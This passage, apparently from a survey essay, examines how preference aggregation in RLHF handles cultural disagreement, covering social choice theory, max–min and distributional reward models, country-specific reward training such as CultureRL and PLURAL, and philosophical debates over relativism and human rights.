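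Halpern and colleagues describe one remedy that gives less weight to answers with many near-copies. Someone must then decide how similar two answers have to be to count as near-copies. A designer from one culture might see advice to obey a parent and advice to consult one as nearly the same, while a rater from another culture might see them as opposites.

### Arrow's theorem

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that no rule for combining rankings avoids every such problem. His theorem concerns choices among three or more options, and Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, set out its conditions:

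- **Any rankings:** the rule works whatever rankings people submit.
- **A consistent result:** the group's ranking covers every pair of options, and if it puts A above B and B above C, it puts A above C.
- **Unanimity:** if everyone prefers A to B, so does the group.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives:** the group's order of A and B depends only on how individuals order A and B.
- **No dictator:** no single person's preferences always prevail.

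No rule can meet all five conditions. Idealised RLHF meets four of them but breaks independence, since removing C reversed the order of A and B without anyone changing their mind about either.

Real reward models can also rank an answer above one that every rater prefers. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof that this can happen when a model scores answers by shared features. Training fits the model to all the comparisons together, and the best overall fit may get a unanimous comparison wrong. The proof does not show how often this happens.

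Arrow's theorem doesn't make fair combination hopeless. Conitzer and colleagues conclude that a rule without dictators or vetoes has to relax independence, and many reasonable rules do. The difficulty is that these rules disagree. In their example, 23 people rank three options:

| People | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | A | B | C |
| 4 | A | C | B |
| 9 | B | C | A |
| 4 | C | A | B |
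| 2 | C | B | A |

Any of the three options can win, depending on the rule. The Borda count picks C. Instant runoff, which removes the option with the fewest first places and counts again, picks A. The majority preferences form a cycle, since 12 people prefer A to B, 13 prefer B to C, and 15 prefer C to A. Ranked pairs drops the narrowest of these majorities and picks B.

### Choosing the rule on purpose

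Social choice theory is the study of how groups can turn conflicting preferences into decisions. Conitzer and colleagues argue that developers should use it to decide whom to ask, what to ask them and how to combine the answers. They expect this approach to lead to fairer systems, fewer factual blind spots and wider public acceptance.

In one proposal, several raters rank the same answers, an explicit rule combines the rankings, and the reward model learns from the result. In another, a model predicts how each member of a representative population would rate an answer, and a rule combines the predictions. The second is easier to repeat with a different rule, but it relies on simulated people, and in PRISM-X the simulated participants were much more alike than the real ones.

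An explicit rule for combining people's preferences requires records of their individual choices. Xu and colleagues note that the preference dataset HelpSteer2 originally contained only the average of several raters' scores, and that its makers later released the individual scores. Nobody could have tried another way of combining the scores with only the averages.

The Borda count can also reward raters for misreporting their preferences, as Siththaranjan and colleagues point out. In the job example, the 60% who want A could pretend to rank B last. The totals would become 1.2 for A, 1.0 for C and 0.8 for B, and A would win.

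*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) compares training methods by their worst-case results. It defines a method's distortion as the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method delivers, in the worst case. Nash learning from human feedback has the lowest distortion. It trains a chatbot whose answers no other chatbot could beat in more than half of comparisons. When raters nearly always choose the answer they like better, RLHF's distortion is at least about twice as high. The usual penalty for drifting from the starting model can make RLHF's distortion far higher, or even unlimited, depending on how developers choose the pairs to compare.

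But a good guarantee about the average does not protect a minority. In the job example, A beats both B and C by 60% to 40%. Without a penalty for drift, Nash learning would therefore give A every time, and 40% of people would always get the answer they ranked last.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) reports that, in practice, RLHF rarely uses methods from social choice theory and settles disagreement between raters only implicitly.

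### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average with a max–min rule, which makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible. The method first sorts raters into groups without using demographic labels. It assigns each rater to whichever of several reward functions best predicts their choices, refits each function to the raters assigned to it, and repeats both steps. Then, at each step of training the chatbot, it finds the group whose reward is currently lowest and adjusts the chatbot to raise it.

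In a small test with GPT-2, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive film reviews and 20% wanted short ones. A single reward function produced positive but long reviews, while the max–min rule produced reviews that were both positive and short.

Chakraborty and colleagues then used GPT-4 to simulate two groups of people with different tastes, and trained a single reward model on mixtures of their choices. The table shows how often the reward model picked the answer each group preferred, compared with 50% for guessing.

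| Majority to minority | Accuracy for the majority | Accuracy for the minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 67% | 70% |
| 2 to 1 | 73% | 49% |
| 6 to 1 | 72% | 45% |
| 10 to 1 | 72% | 42% |

Even at 2 to 1, the reward model predicted the minority's preferences no better than guessing. At 10 to 1 it did worse than guessing, so training a chatbot on its scores would tend to move the chatbot away from what the minority wanted.

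The team also trained chatbots from a model called Tulu 2 and had GPT-4 judge how often each group would prefer their answers to the original model's. Averaged over three datasets, the max–min chatbot won 57% of the time for both groups. A chatbot trained with one reward function on 10-to-1 data won 55% of the time for the majority and 45% for the minority.

This comparison probably overstates the max–min rule's advantage, because the set-up description suggests that its reward functions came from evenly mixed groups. With evenly mixed data, a single reward function won 55% and 53% of the time, so balancing the data would have achieved much of the improvement. The test also used only 50 prompts, too few to support strong conclusions about the remaining gap.

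A film review can be both positive and short, but a chatbot cannot advise someone both to leave and to stay. Suppose each group gets 1 point for its preferred answer and 0 for the other. The max–min rule would then give each answer half the time, whether the minority is 30% of the population or 1%. With a 30% minority, half of all users would get the answer they prefer, compared with 70% if the chatbot always gave the majority's answer.

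Applying the rule also requires a way to tell which group is worst off. The raters' choices do not show this, because the Bradley–Terry model uses only differences between rewards. The developer has to put the groups' rewards on a common scale, and a different scale could change which group the rule helps.

Some newer methods are less strict than the max–min rule. *APPA* (2026) gradually raises the weight of groups that have received lower rewards so far, and reports a better balance between fairness and overall performance than a strict max–min rule. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) maximises a weighted total of everyone's welfare while limiting how much any person or group may lose, though someone still has to set that limit. The max–min rule is a special case of this method.

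### Keeping a range of rewards

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest recording the disagreement. Their reward model gives each answer a distribution of possible rewards instead of one number. An answer that everyone finds moderately good gets a narrow distribution, and one that some people love and others hate gets a wide one, even if the two have the same average.

They tested this on a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters had judged half the comparisons by helpfulness and the other half by harmlessness. The reward model's training data did not label which standard applied to each comparison. When they trained the model on each half separately, differences between the answers explained 89% of the variation in reward for one half and 77% for the other. With the halves combined, the figure fell to 53%, so the method detected the conflict without such labels.

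Using the distribution also made the reward model safer. The team used prompts designed to trick a chatbot into harmful answers and checked how often a reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model did so 25% of the time, compared with 13% for a version that judged each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution. That version's accuracy on helpfulness was only two percentage points lower.

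The hidden difference in this experiment was between two instructions to raters, not two cultures. If the difference were cultural, caution could have an unwelcome effect. A reply that offers a grieving person religious comfort would probably have a wide distribution of rewards. Judging it by the lowest ones would teach the chatbot to avoid it, even with the users who would value it most. The method is more promising as a warning, because it can show a developer which answers divide people before anyone decides what to do about them.

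### One rater, one country or one culture?

Every rule that averages preferences gives each group a weight, even if nobody chose one. Chakraborty and colleagues show that in ordinary RLHF a group's share of the feedback acts as its weight:

combined preference = sum over groups of (group's share of the feedback × group's preference)

If everyone in PRISM gave the same amount of feedback, the 300 British participants together would have about 11 times the weight of the roughly 27 in a typical smaller national study.

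Other weights can reverse the result. Suppose 1,000 raters in three invented countries choose between taking the job (A) and talking to the parent first (B):

| Country | Raters | Population | Prefer A |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 600 | 50 million | 70% |
| X | 200 | 30 million | 40% |
| Y | 200 | 120 million | 30% |

Suppose also that X and Y share a culture and W has a different one. The next table is for a base model that is equally likely to give each answer.

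| Equal weight for each | Combined preference for A | Chatbot gives A at β = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Rater | 56% | 77% |
| Country | 47% | 34% |
| Culture | 52.5% | 62% |
| Inhabitant | 41.5% | 15% |

The same feedback can produce a chatbot that usually recommends taking the job or one that rarely does, depending on how the feedback is weighted. Weighting raters equally gives more influence to countries where the budget paid for more raters. Weighting countries equally gives each inhabitant of X four times the influence of an inhabitant of Y. Weighting inhabitants equally avoids this imbalance, but worldwide it would let a few very populous countries outweigh most of the others.

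Giving each culture equal weight requires a list of cultures, and whoever writes the list can change the outcome. If the list counted X and Y as separate cultures, their combined weight would rise from a half to two thirds, and B would win. People also belong to several groups at once. Wu and Bodhwani point out that a simple weighted average does not work for overlapping groups, so a developer who weights by both nationality and religion needs a more careful method.

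### Weighting by stake

A developer might instead give more weight to the people an answer affects most. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American subsidy for low-income students, so RLHF trains the chatbot to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant raises utility by 20 points for the 20% of users who need it and lowers it by 1 point for everyone else. Average utility would rise by 3.2 points, yet 80% of users would vote against mentioning it.

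More raters would not fix this. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover average utility from such comparisons, because a choice doesn't show how much it matters to the person making it. Halpern and colleagues add that if each rater makes only one comparison, a population that doesn't care can look the same as one split between two passionate camps. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons per rater can be enough to tell them apart. The time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

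Asking people directly how much they care invites exaggeration. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, two raters score an answer 6 out of 10 and a third thinks it deserves 3. The third rater can lower the average from 5 to 4 by claiming 0. Exaggerating wouldn't change the median, which is 6 either way, but using the median would also ignore the students who need the grant.

Wojtowicz and colleagues face a similar trade-off. One of their methods removes the incentive to exaggerate by counting only which option each person prefers, but this discards information about how much each person has at stake. Another picks a person at random and follows their preferences. Under the second method, nobody gains by lying and a 30% minority gets its way 30% of the time, but strong feelings still count no more than weak ones.

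A developer could instead estimate stakes from facts, for example by giving Senegalese raters more weight on a question about marriage in Senegal. The developer would then have to decide whose stake is greatest, and the women in those marriages might disagree with the men.

### Who sets the weights?

At present the developer usually decides whose preferences count, often just by choosing whom to hire. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), a chatbot trained on pooled choices from an unrepresentative group of contractors follows an implicit aggregation rule, not society's preferences. The survey also describes some of the links between newer methods and social choice theory as not yet settled practice.

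A chatbot can also determine the rule for combining people's preferences. *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (2026) considers language models that recommend one option to two people with different tastes. Adding up the two people's ratings may favour one option, while avoiding the lowest rating may favour another. A model that recommends a single option without being told which rule to use therefore makes a choice that the two people might have wanted to make themselves.

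Before training, a developer could calculate which answer to each prompt wins under several ways of weighting people's preferences. On many prompts, the same answer would win under all of them. The developer could publish the prompts where the winner changes and ask the people affected which weights they would accept, though it would still have to decide how to count their replies.

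## Can a system learn a separate reward function for each culture?

People have to outvote one another only when they share a reward function. A developer could instead train one for Brazil and another for Japan, but would then have to decide what each should make the chatbot do. In 2024, Sorensen and colleagues distinguished three aims for systems that serve people with different values. Wu and Bodhwani illustrate them with the question of whether a city should have more car-free streets:

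- **Overton pluralism:** the chatbot presents the range of views that people support, such as more car-free streets, more with exemptions, or no change. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that the public considers acceptable.
- **Steerable pluralism:** the chatbot follows a group or value that someone specifies, such as access for people with limited mobility.
- **Distributional pluralism:** the chatbot gives each answer as often as people do. If 50%, 30% and 20% of people favour the three options, its answers split the same way.

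A separate reward function for each culture mainly serves the second aim.

### Learning values from a cooking game

In *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines*, Oliveira, Li and colleagues (2023) used inverse reinforcement learning to infer two groups' reward functions from their behaviour. They recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to help others more, because earlier research describes Latino Americans as more collectivist.

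Each participant controlled a cook in a simplified version of the video game *Overcooked*. A soup needed three onions and earned 10 points, and each round lasted 60 seconds. The computer controlled a second cook, who had to walk farther for onions. Participants could leave an onion for this cook on a bridge between the kitchens, but this took time from their own soups and earned them nothing.

In the first round, Latino participants shared 0.24 onions per soup and White participants 0.14, a difference of about one onion for every ten soups. Cohen's d was 0.40, so the groups overlapped a great deal.

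The team cut the first round into 2,958 short sequences, each starting when a participant picked up an onion and ending when the onion went into the pot or onto the bridge. About one in six ended with sharing. The team then trained a small neural network to assign a reward to each moment, based on 18 numbers such as the cook's position and whether an onion was on the bridge. They adjusted the network until a simulated cook maximising this reward moved much as the participants had.

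The team trained one network on the Latino participants' sequences and another on the White participants'. Both gave a high reward for onions in the pot, which was the point of the game. The Latino network gave more reward than the White one for an onion on the bridge, and also for the other cook holding an onion. To summarise how altruistic each network was, the team calculated:

sharing ratio = average reward per step when sharing an onion ÷ average reward per step when cooking it

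The ratio was higher for the Latino network than for the White one. Both ratios fell between those of two comparison networks, one trained only on sharing and the other only on cooking.

Oliveira and colleagues then applied the networks, without further training, to six new kitchens. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of them, more in two and about the same in one. The Latino network had the higher sharing ratio in all six. No people played in these kitchens, so the test shows that the learned difference persists in new settings but doesn't show whether the networks correctly predict what either group would do there.

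The inferred rewards may also misrepresent why people shared. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026) note in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour. The second cook called for help each time it passed the bridge empty-handed, so some participants may have shared because they were asked, and others because the game seemed unfair. The two groups would behave differently if the second cook stayed silent.

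Recent experience also affected how much participants shared. In the second round, participants switched sides, and the computer helped half of them. Those who were helped shared more in the third round, while the others hardly changed. The difference between Latino and White participants was statistically significant only in the first round, so a system trained on data from the third might have learned a smaller cultural difference.

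Ethnicity, gender, age and politics together explained only 8% of the variation in sharing, and gender had a larger effect than ethnicity. A reward function for "Latino Americans" would therefore be a poor guide to any one of them. It would be an even worse guide to people in Mexico or Peru, since everyone in the study lived in the United States.

### Training on what makes a country different

The PRISM dataset has too few participants in most countries to train a good reward model for each from scratch. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) instead adjusts a general reward model with one country's preferences at a time, for Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada.

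Many of a Chilean rater's choices would be the same anywhere, such as preferring a reply that answers the question. The method therefore removes pairs of answers on which the general model already agrees with the rater. It then gives each remaining pair a weight:

weight = exp((general score of the chosen answer − general score of the rejected answer) ÷ β), with a maximum of 1

Here β sets how quickly the weight falls as the disagreement grows. (It is not the β in the formula for a trained chatbot.) For example, a South African rater asked how many countries use the death penalty, and preferred a reply that gave a number to one that said a precise number was difficult to provide. The general model scored these replies −0.06 and 1.02, which implies only a 25% chance that the rater would prefer the first. The pair stays in the training data, with a weight of 0.34 if β is 1.

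Oh and colleagues reason that a mild disagreement probably reflects a real cultural difference, while a strong one may come from a careless rater or an extreme opinion. One of their own examples suggests that a strong disagreement can also come from an error in the general model. An older Canadian asked how to start learning Japanese and rejected a reply that began "I am 58 and have always wanted to learn a new language". The general model strongly preferred that reply, although it sounds like the learner instead of the teacher. The formula would give this pair a weight of about 0.002, so training would almost ignore the rater's correct judgment.

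The table shows how often each version correctly predicted the choices of people it had not been trained on, averaged over the seven countries. The last column includes only choices that contradicted the general model's predictions, so that model gets all of them wrong.

| Training on the country's preferences | All choices | Choices that contradicted the general model |
|---|---|---|
| None (general model) | 58.6% | 0% |
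| All pairs, equal weights | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filtering only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weighting only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Both, with tuned settings | 63.4% | 28.7% |

Filtering alone did worse than guessing, because the model saw only examples of disagreement and learned to disagree too often. The combined method did best, and choosing pairs this way worked better than removing the same number at random. But the combined method beat ordinary training by only 1.3 percentage points, and the team seems to have chosen its settings using the same data it tested on. With a larger general model, Tülu 3, the best version gained 0.15 points.

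The largest gain, almost seven points, was in Mexico with the untuned version. Mexico's scores differ by multiples of about 0.8 points, which suggests a test of roughly 120 pairs. The gain would then be about eight pairs, from a handful of people who all wrote in English.

The last column raises a more basic doubt about what the method learned. When a country's raters disagreed with the general model, the tuned version still agreed with the general model about seven times in ten. Oh and colleagues do not want the tuned version to match the raters every time, because some disagreements are mistakes. But it matched them hardly more often than after ordinary training, so the country's reward model did not learn most of what made its raters' choices distinctive.

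### Rewarding the most common answer

In *CultureRL*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) took norms from the World Values Survey instead of asking people to compare answers. They kept 62 questions whose most common answer differed between countries and that GPT-4o classified as relevant to core cultural themes. For each country, they turned the most common answers into statements and sorted these into eight topics. One statement for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.

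During training, a small Qwen model answered questions, and GPT-4o-mini compared each answer with the country's statements on the closest topic. An answer scored 1 if it supported at least one statement and contradicted none, −1 if it contradicted any, and 0 if it was evasive or unrelated. The training algorithm then made an answer more likely if it scored above the average for answers to the same question.

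Like the previous method, this one pursues steerable pluralism. It raised the match between the model's survey answers and Iraqis' from 71 to 86 out of 100, compared with 75 after fine-tuning on example answers. For the United States, the match rose only from 74 to 77. The norms came from the same survey, so these scores partly measure how well the model retained its training. But on a separate questionnaire about national culture, Zhao and colleagues' method also beat fine-tuning in eight of the nine countries they studied.

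A model trained on all nine countries together matched the World Values Survey better than the single-country models did for every country except Iraq. It had nine times as many training questions, and some of what it learned about one country may have helped with others.

The reward treats common opinions as rules. Suppose 55% of a country agrees that adult children must care for their parents and 45% disagrees. An answer that supports the duty earns 1 point and one that rejects it loses 1 point, just as if everyone agreed. An answer that fairly presents both views may lose a point for including the minority view, so this reward can work against Overton pluralism.

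In one test, a user asked whether someone who had cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care home or funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms answered yes, because "In Iraqi cultural values, family is very important". The fine-tuned model described the conflict and listed considerations. Zhao and colleagues prefer the first answer because it is more decisive and closer to the Iraqi norms. Someone who has cut off their family might find the second more useful, regardless of what most Iraqis think.

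### Inferring what kind of user is asking

A system could also learn types of user from the preference data, without data on anyone's nationality. Oh and colleagues describe two such methods. PAL represents each user as a mixture of a few typical preference patterns learned from many people's choices. VPL uses a neural network to compress a user's choices into a short code, which the reward model then uses.

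In a simplified case with two types of user, a few choices can be enough to identify a user's type. Suppose type 1 users score advice to talk to a parent 2 points higher than advice to take a distant job, and type 2 users do the reverse. Under the Bradley–Terry model, type 1 users will choose the advice to talk to a parent 88% of the time, and type 2 users will choose it 12% of the time. If both types are equally common, a user who chooses that advice once has an 88% chance of being type 1, and a user who chooses it twice in a row has a 98% chance. With a gap of only half a point, it would take six consistent choices to reach 95%.

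These methods are a form of steerable pluralism in which the system follows a person instead of a group. Oh and colleagues say that researchers have tested them mostly on artificial data or on preferences between images, and have reported averages over all users. Good averages could hide poor results for people from a particular country. PRISM-X did test individual adjustments with real people, but the benefit was small.

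Wu and Bodhwani also warn against treating a learned type as a culture. A type that predicts choices well might consist of people who like short answers. They suggest checking whether the same types appear in different samples, whether they predict answers to new questions, and whether people agree with the labels researchers give them.

### From survey answers to half a million comparisons

Collecting enough real preferences in every country would be expensive. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) used language models to turn existing survey answers into preference data. The answers came from the Integrated Values Survey, which has 156,658 respondents in 92 countries and mostly used face-to-face interviews with nationally representative samples. The team kept 41 groups of questions about how people should live or behave, and removed questions about facts or personal habits.

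The researchers then selected 100 people from each of 20 countries to match the national mix of sex, age and education. Using each person's background and survey answers, a language model wrote five everyday dilemmas for each group of questions, each with a reply the person would probably prefer and one they would probably reject. A second step expanded both replies into the style of a chatbot. In one dilemma, a Zimbabwean asks whether caring for elderly parents can come before military service.

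The paper reports about 500,000 comparisons, although 2,000 people, 41 groups and five dilemmas multiply to 410,000. The team checked 50 by hand and found 98% faithful to the survey answers. Details were occasionally wrong, such as a cannabis shop in Japan, where the drug is illegal. The conversion also preserved much of the difference between countries. A simple classifier identified which of five countries a person came from 89% of the time using the survey answers and 78% using the comparisons, against 20% for guessing.

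Agarwal and colleagues then trained a separate version of a small Llama chatbot for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe, using the comparisons directly, without a reward model. To test these versions on different questions, they used GLOBE, a study of about 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. GLOBE scores each society on nine dimensions, such as how much people value achievement or accept unequal power. The chatbots answered 100 dilemmas per dimension, and GPT-5 Mini scored each answer from 1 to 7. A chatbot's error was the average gap between its scores and the country's GLOBE scores.

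For India, the error fell by 27.7%, from 1.30 to 0.94 points. The smallest reduction was 15.7%, for Japan. Telling the original chatbot which country the user came from reduced the error by at most 6.3%. The same amount of training data reduced the error by 18% when it was based on real respondents and by 7% when it was based on invented Indian characters, so the survey answers themselves seem to matter.

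The team also recruited 176 people in India, Brazil and Japan to judge which answer in a pair was more typical of values commonly held in their country. The participants did not know which model wrote each answer.

| PLURAL version compared with | India | Brazil | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | 72% | 58% | 71% |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 62% | 52% | – |

The figures show how often people chose the version trained on PLURAL. Neither Brazilian result was statistically distinguishable from an even split. The team used only the 36 dilemmas on which the two models' automatic scores differed most, so the preference might be weaker in ordinary conversations. About three quarters of the Indian and Brazilian judges were men, and most were under 30.

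The comparison also doesn't show whether people would want these answers. One Japanese judge wrote that society values harmony but that they personally cared more about individual expression. The judges also said which answer was closer to their own values, but Agarwal and colleagues did not analyse these replies because the sample was too small to represent a country.

### Flattening and caricature

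A model can misrepresent cultures by making them too similar, which Wu and Bodhwani call flattening, or too different, which they call caricature.

The models trained on PLURAL differed from one another much less than the five countries did. On average, two countries' GLOBE scores differed by 0.49 points per dimension, while two models' scores differed by only 0.09, about 18% as much. Training the models only to imitate the preferred replies, without using the rejected ones, raised this to 30%, so the training method explains some of the reduction.

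Each model came closer to its country while the models stayed similar, which can happen if training moves them all in the same direction. Suppose three countries score 3, 4 and 5 on some dimension and the original model scores 6. If training produces models that score 4.9, 5.0 and 5.1, the error falls in every country, mostly because of the shared shift. Some of PLURAL's improvement could have come from such a shift. Researchers could check by testing the Indian model against Japan's scores and the Japanese model against India's. Agarwal and colleagues also tested models on Brazil, partly because it is farther from the global average than India. Training on PLURAL reduced the error of two Qwen models for Brazil, but only by 6% to 7%.

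Caricature can look like success if researchers check only whether a model moves in the right direction. Wu and Bodhwani recommend measuring how much closer it gets:

improvement = distance from the group before steering − distance after steering

Suppose 60% of a country agrees with a statement, and a model agrees 40% of the time by default and 95% of the time when a user asks for that country's view. Asking moves the model from 20 points below the country's figure to 35 points above it, so the improvement is −15 points. Wu and Bodhwani also suggest including questions that groups answer in nearly the same way, to detect when a model's answers differ between groups that hardly do.

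CultureRL has a higher risk of caricature because its reward keeps only the most common answer, but the blind judgements of PLURAL can't rule it out there. Judges asked to pick the more typical answer might choose an exaggerated one because it is easy to recognise. One Indian judge called a suggestion to keep an extended family in touch through WhatsApp "quintessentially Indian". That could be a sign of real local knowledge, but a stereotype might have earned the same praise.

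Agarwal and colleagues reply that ignoring culture is also harmful, because a model without cultural information falls back on its defaults, which tend to be Western. They think a model risks stereotyping if it always assumes its user holds the average views of their country, but misses real differences if it ignores those averages. They leave the question of when a model should use the averages to further research.

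### When a country is the wrong label

A model trained on national data can lose minority views that the data contains. PLURAL preserves the variety of its respondents' answers, but a group making up 5% of a country would supply only about five of the 100 people sampled there. The number could be lower, because the team matched the sample for sex, age and education but not for religion or ethnicity. Training one model on all 100 people then combines their preferences, as a single reward function does for the whole world.

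The model could learn to distinguish cultures, because most dilemmas in PLURAL mention something about the person, such as being a mother in a small Zimbabwean village. But it might then assume that every village mother wants the same advice. Wu and Bodhwani accept using demographic labels to define a group and check how well a model serves it, but not to infer what a particular member believes.

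National models fit people with more than one culture badly. A woman who grew up in Iraq and lives in Germany might follow Iraqi norms about caring for parents and German norms about work. A model for either country would be wrong about one of these, and an average of the two models could be wrong about both. A method that infers a person's type from their choices could do better, but only if its training data included other people with a similar combination of values.

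Often a system would also have to guess the user's culture from their language, location or name. Suppose a national model suits users 75% of the time when the guess is right and 55% when it is wrong, while one shared model suits them 70% of the time. National models would then be better on average only if the guess were right more than three-quarters of the time. Wrong guesses would mostly affect migrants, minorities and others who are unusual for where they live.

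A system could avoid guessing by asking users which perspective they want. It could also aim for Overton pluralism and tell the adult child with a distant job offer that many people see care for parents as a duty, while others would put the job first. Wu and Bodhwani would judge such an answer by the share of people's supported views that it includes and the share of its included views that have real support. If people support four views and an answer presents five, including three of those four, it scores 75% on the first measure and 60% on the second. Researchers have paid less attention to Overton pluralism. Of the 29 studies that Wu and Bodhwani could classify by both aim and population, only four pursued it, and none of the four examined countries separately.

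## Should a reward function reflect every culture's values?

A reward model that perfectly predicted the choices of people in one country would show its developer what they approve of, but the developer would still need a reason to make a chatbot act on it. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, argues that studying what people do or believe is not enough to work out what they ought to do, because they could be mistaken. The developer also needs a moral premise, such as "communities should live by their own values" or "nobody should impose values on others", and people disagree about these premises too.

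A single case can show how the main views differ. A woman tells a chatbot that her parents have chosen a husband for her. She feels nothing for him and asks whether she should obey.

### What follows from disagreement?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) separates two claims that are easy to confuse:

- **Descriptive relativism:** societies disagree deeply and widely about morality, and their disagreements matter much more than their agreements.
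- **Moral relativism:** no moral judgement is true or justified for everyone, only relative to the traditions, convictions or practices of some group. Philosophers call this metaethical relativism.

Surveys only partly support descriptive relativism. People in 42 countries ranked three trolley dilemmas in the same order but differed over how acceptable each sacrifice was. In *Descriptive relativism*, Wong (1998) adds that societies with the same basic values may apply them differently because their conditions differ. Where a bad match can leave a woman destitute, for example, parents who choose their daughter's husband may care about her welfare as much as parents who let her choose. Relativists reply that different conditions can't explain some disagreements, such as whether to sacrifice one innocent person for a hundred others.

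Even deep disagreement would not establish moral relativism. Doctors once disagreed about whether bad air caused cholera, and that did not make both sides right. Objectivists, who think moral judgements are true or false for everyone, say that most moral disagreements persist because somebody has made a mistake or let prejudice or self-interest interfere. A relativist must show that some disagreements would survive among reasonable and well-informed people. Even then, perhaps nobody knows what is right, or moral judgements are neither true nor false.

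It is also hard to derive tolerance from relativism. Wong (1998), in *Moral relativism*, defines normative relativism as the doctrine that it is wrong to judge or interfere with the practices of people who have a different morality. If this rule binds everyone, it is the kind of universal truth that moral relativists deny, but if it binds only societies that accept it, a society that believes in interfering has no reason to obey it. A developer therefore can't infer from cultural disagreement alone that each culture should get a chatbot with its own values.

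### The case for local values

Wong, who defends a form of relativism, describes two approaches to morality. One emphasises relationships, family and community, and the other emphasises rights and individual freedom. If reasonable people can live by either, a reward function that always favours independence imposes the rights-based approach on people who live by the other. The American Anthropological Association took a similar view in 1947, while the United Nations was debating human rights. It declared that nobody can show one culture's values to be better than another's, in reaction to a long-standing European assumption of superiority.

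Communitarians, who think that people's communities are part of who they are, can defend local values without being relativists. Gabriel gives one such argument. A community's shared values help its members cooperate and settle conflicts, so it may be prudent for AI to follow them whether or not they are objectively true. For example, where there are no pensions, old people may depend on their children. Advice to put one's own career first might suit each child who asks, but if most followed it, many parents would have nobody to care for them.

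It is difficult to decide which group's values count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a person may belong to a religion and a nation with opposite views on abortion, and she can't determine from relativism alone which to follow. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) says that critics commonly fault relativism for lacking any criterion for deciding between conflicting moral systems. A chatbot that serves a whole country would face such conflicts constantly.

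Critics also ask how relativists can condemn injustices that a society accepts. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* gives the example of slavery, which would be just by the norms of a slave society. Relativists can reply that Americans who opposed slavery appealed to values their society already held, although this may not explain every case of moral progress. This reply is less helpful to developers, because a reward model trained on the choices of most people in a slave society could score abolitionists' arguments low, even if those arguments followed from the society's deepest principles.

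### Human rights and overlapping consensus

Defenders of universal standards point out that communities sometimes wrong their own members. If a community's approval were the final test, the victims would have no standard to appeal to. A human right gives each person a claim that holds even when the majority opposes it. Gabriel similarly argues that widespread support within a society does not entitle it to use AI for oppression.

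Universal standards do not require everyone to share a moral theory. The American philosopher John Rawls described an overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles for a particular purpose, each for their own reasons. For example, one person may oppose forced marriage because a vow before God must be sincere, and another because adults should control their own lives.

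Gabriel applies this idea to AI. He thinks developers should look for principles that people with different moral beliefs can accept as fair, instead of trying to find the true morality and program it in. Even a developer who found the true morality could not prove it to everyone else, so building it into a powerful system would mean imposing it on them. Human rights are his leading candidate for a global consensus, because thinkers have defended them from within African, Islamic, Western and Confucian traditions.

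A consensus on human rights would rule out some answers but would not rank the rest. Gabriel notes that duties not to harm people have wide support but give little guidance about what to aim for, while rights to goods such as health care give more guidance but are more disputed. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it is unclear what they require of a chatbot in a private conversation.

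Gabriel conceded that claiming a consensus on AI "may be premature". A 2019 review of 84 sets of AI guidelines found convergence on transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy. But the guidelines differed on what these words mean, and few came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel also doubted that developers could easily divide a global technology into versions for different societies. Researchers have since trained copies of one model on different countries' values, which weakens this particular argument for global principles.

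Another of Rawls's ideas, the "veil of ignorance", doesn't require people to agree already. Behind the veil, people choose principles without knowing their own moral beliefs or their place in society. Gabriel thinks they would probably want AI to be safe and, less certainly, to remain under human control and to benefit the worst-off. In the marriage case, someone who might turn out to be the parent or the daughter would probably protect the daughter's power to refuse, because an unwanted marriage usually harms her more than a refusal harms her parents. A critic could object that this reasoning treats family honour as one more personal interest, which already assumes a rights-centred view.

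### Are universal standards Western?

Some governments have argued that human rights ignore cultural differences. Sen (1997), in *Human Rights and Asian Values*, quotes Singapore's warning that universal recognition of human rights can be harmful if it is used "to deny or mask the reality of diversity". He also quotes a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, who said that individuals must put the state's rights before their own. Unlike Singapore's warning, which is about respect between cultures, this claim is about power within a culture, so respect for other cultures gives no reason to accept it.

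In a text on Rediff, Sen says that both Western and non-Western traditions include writings for and against the ideas behind human rights. He denies that the history of ideas divides neatly into a West that values rights and an East that doesn't. The Carnegie Council's *Thinking About Human Rights and Asian Values* gives his examples of Mahatma Gandhi and Sun Yat-sen, who defended democracy and civil rights about a century earlier.

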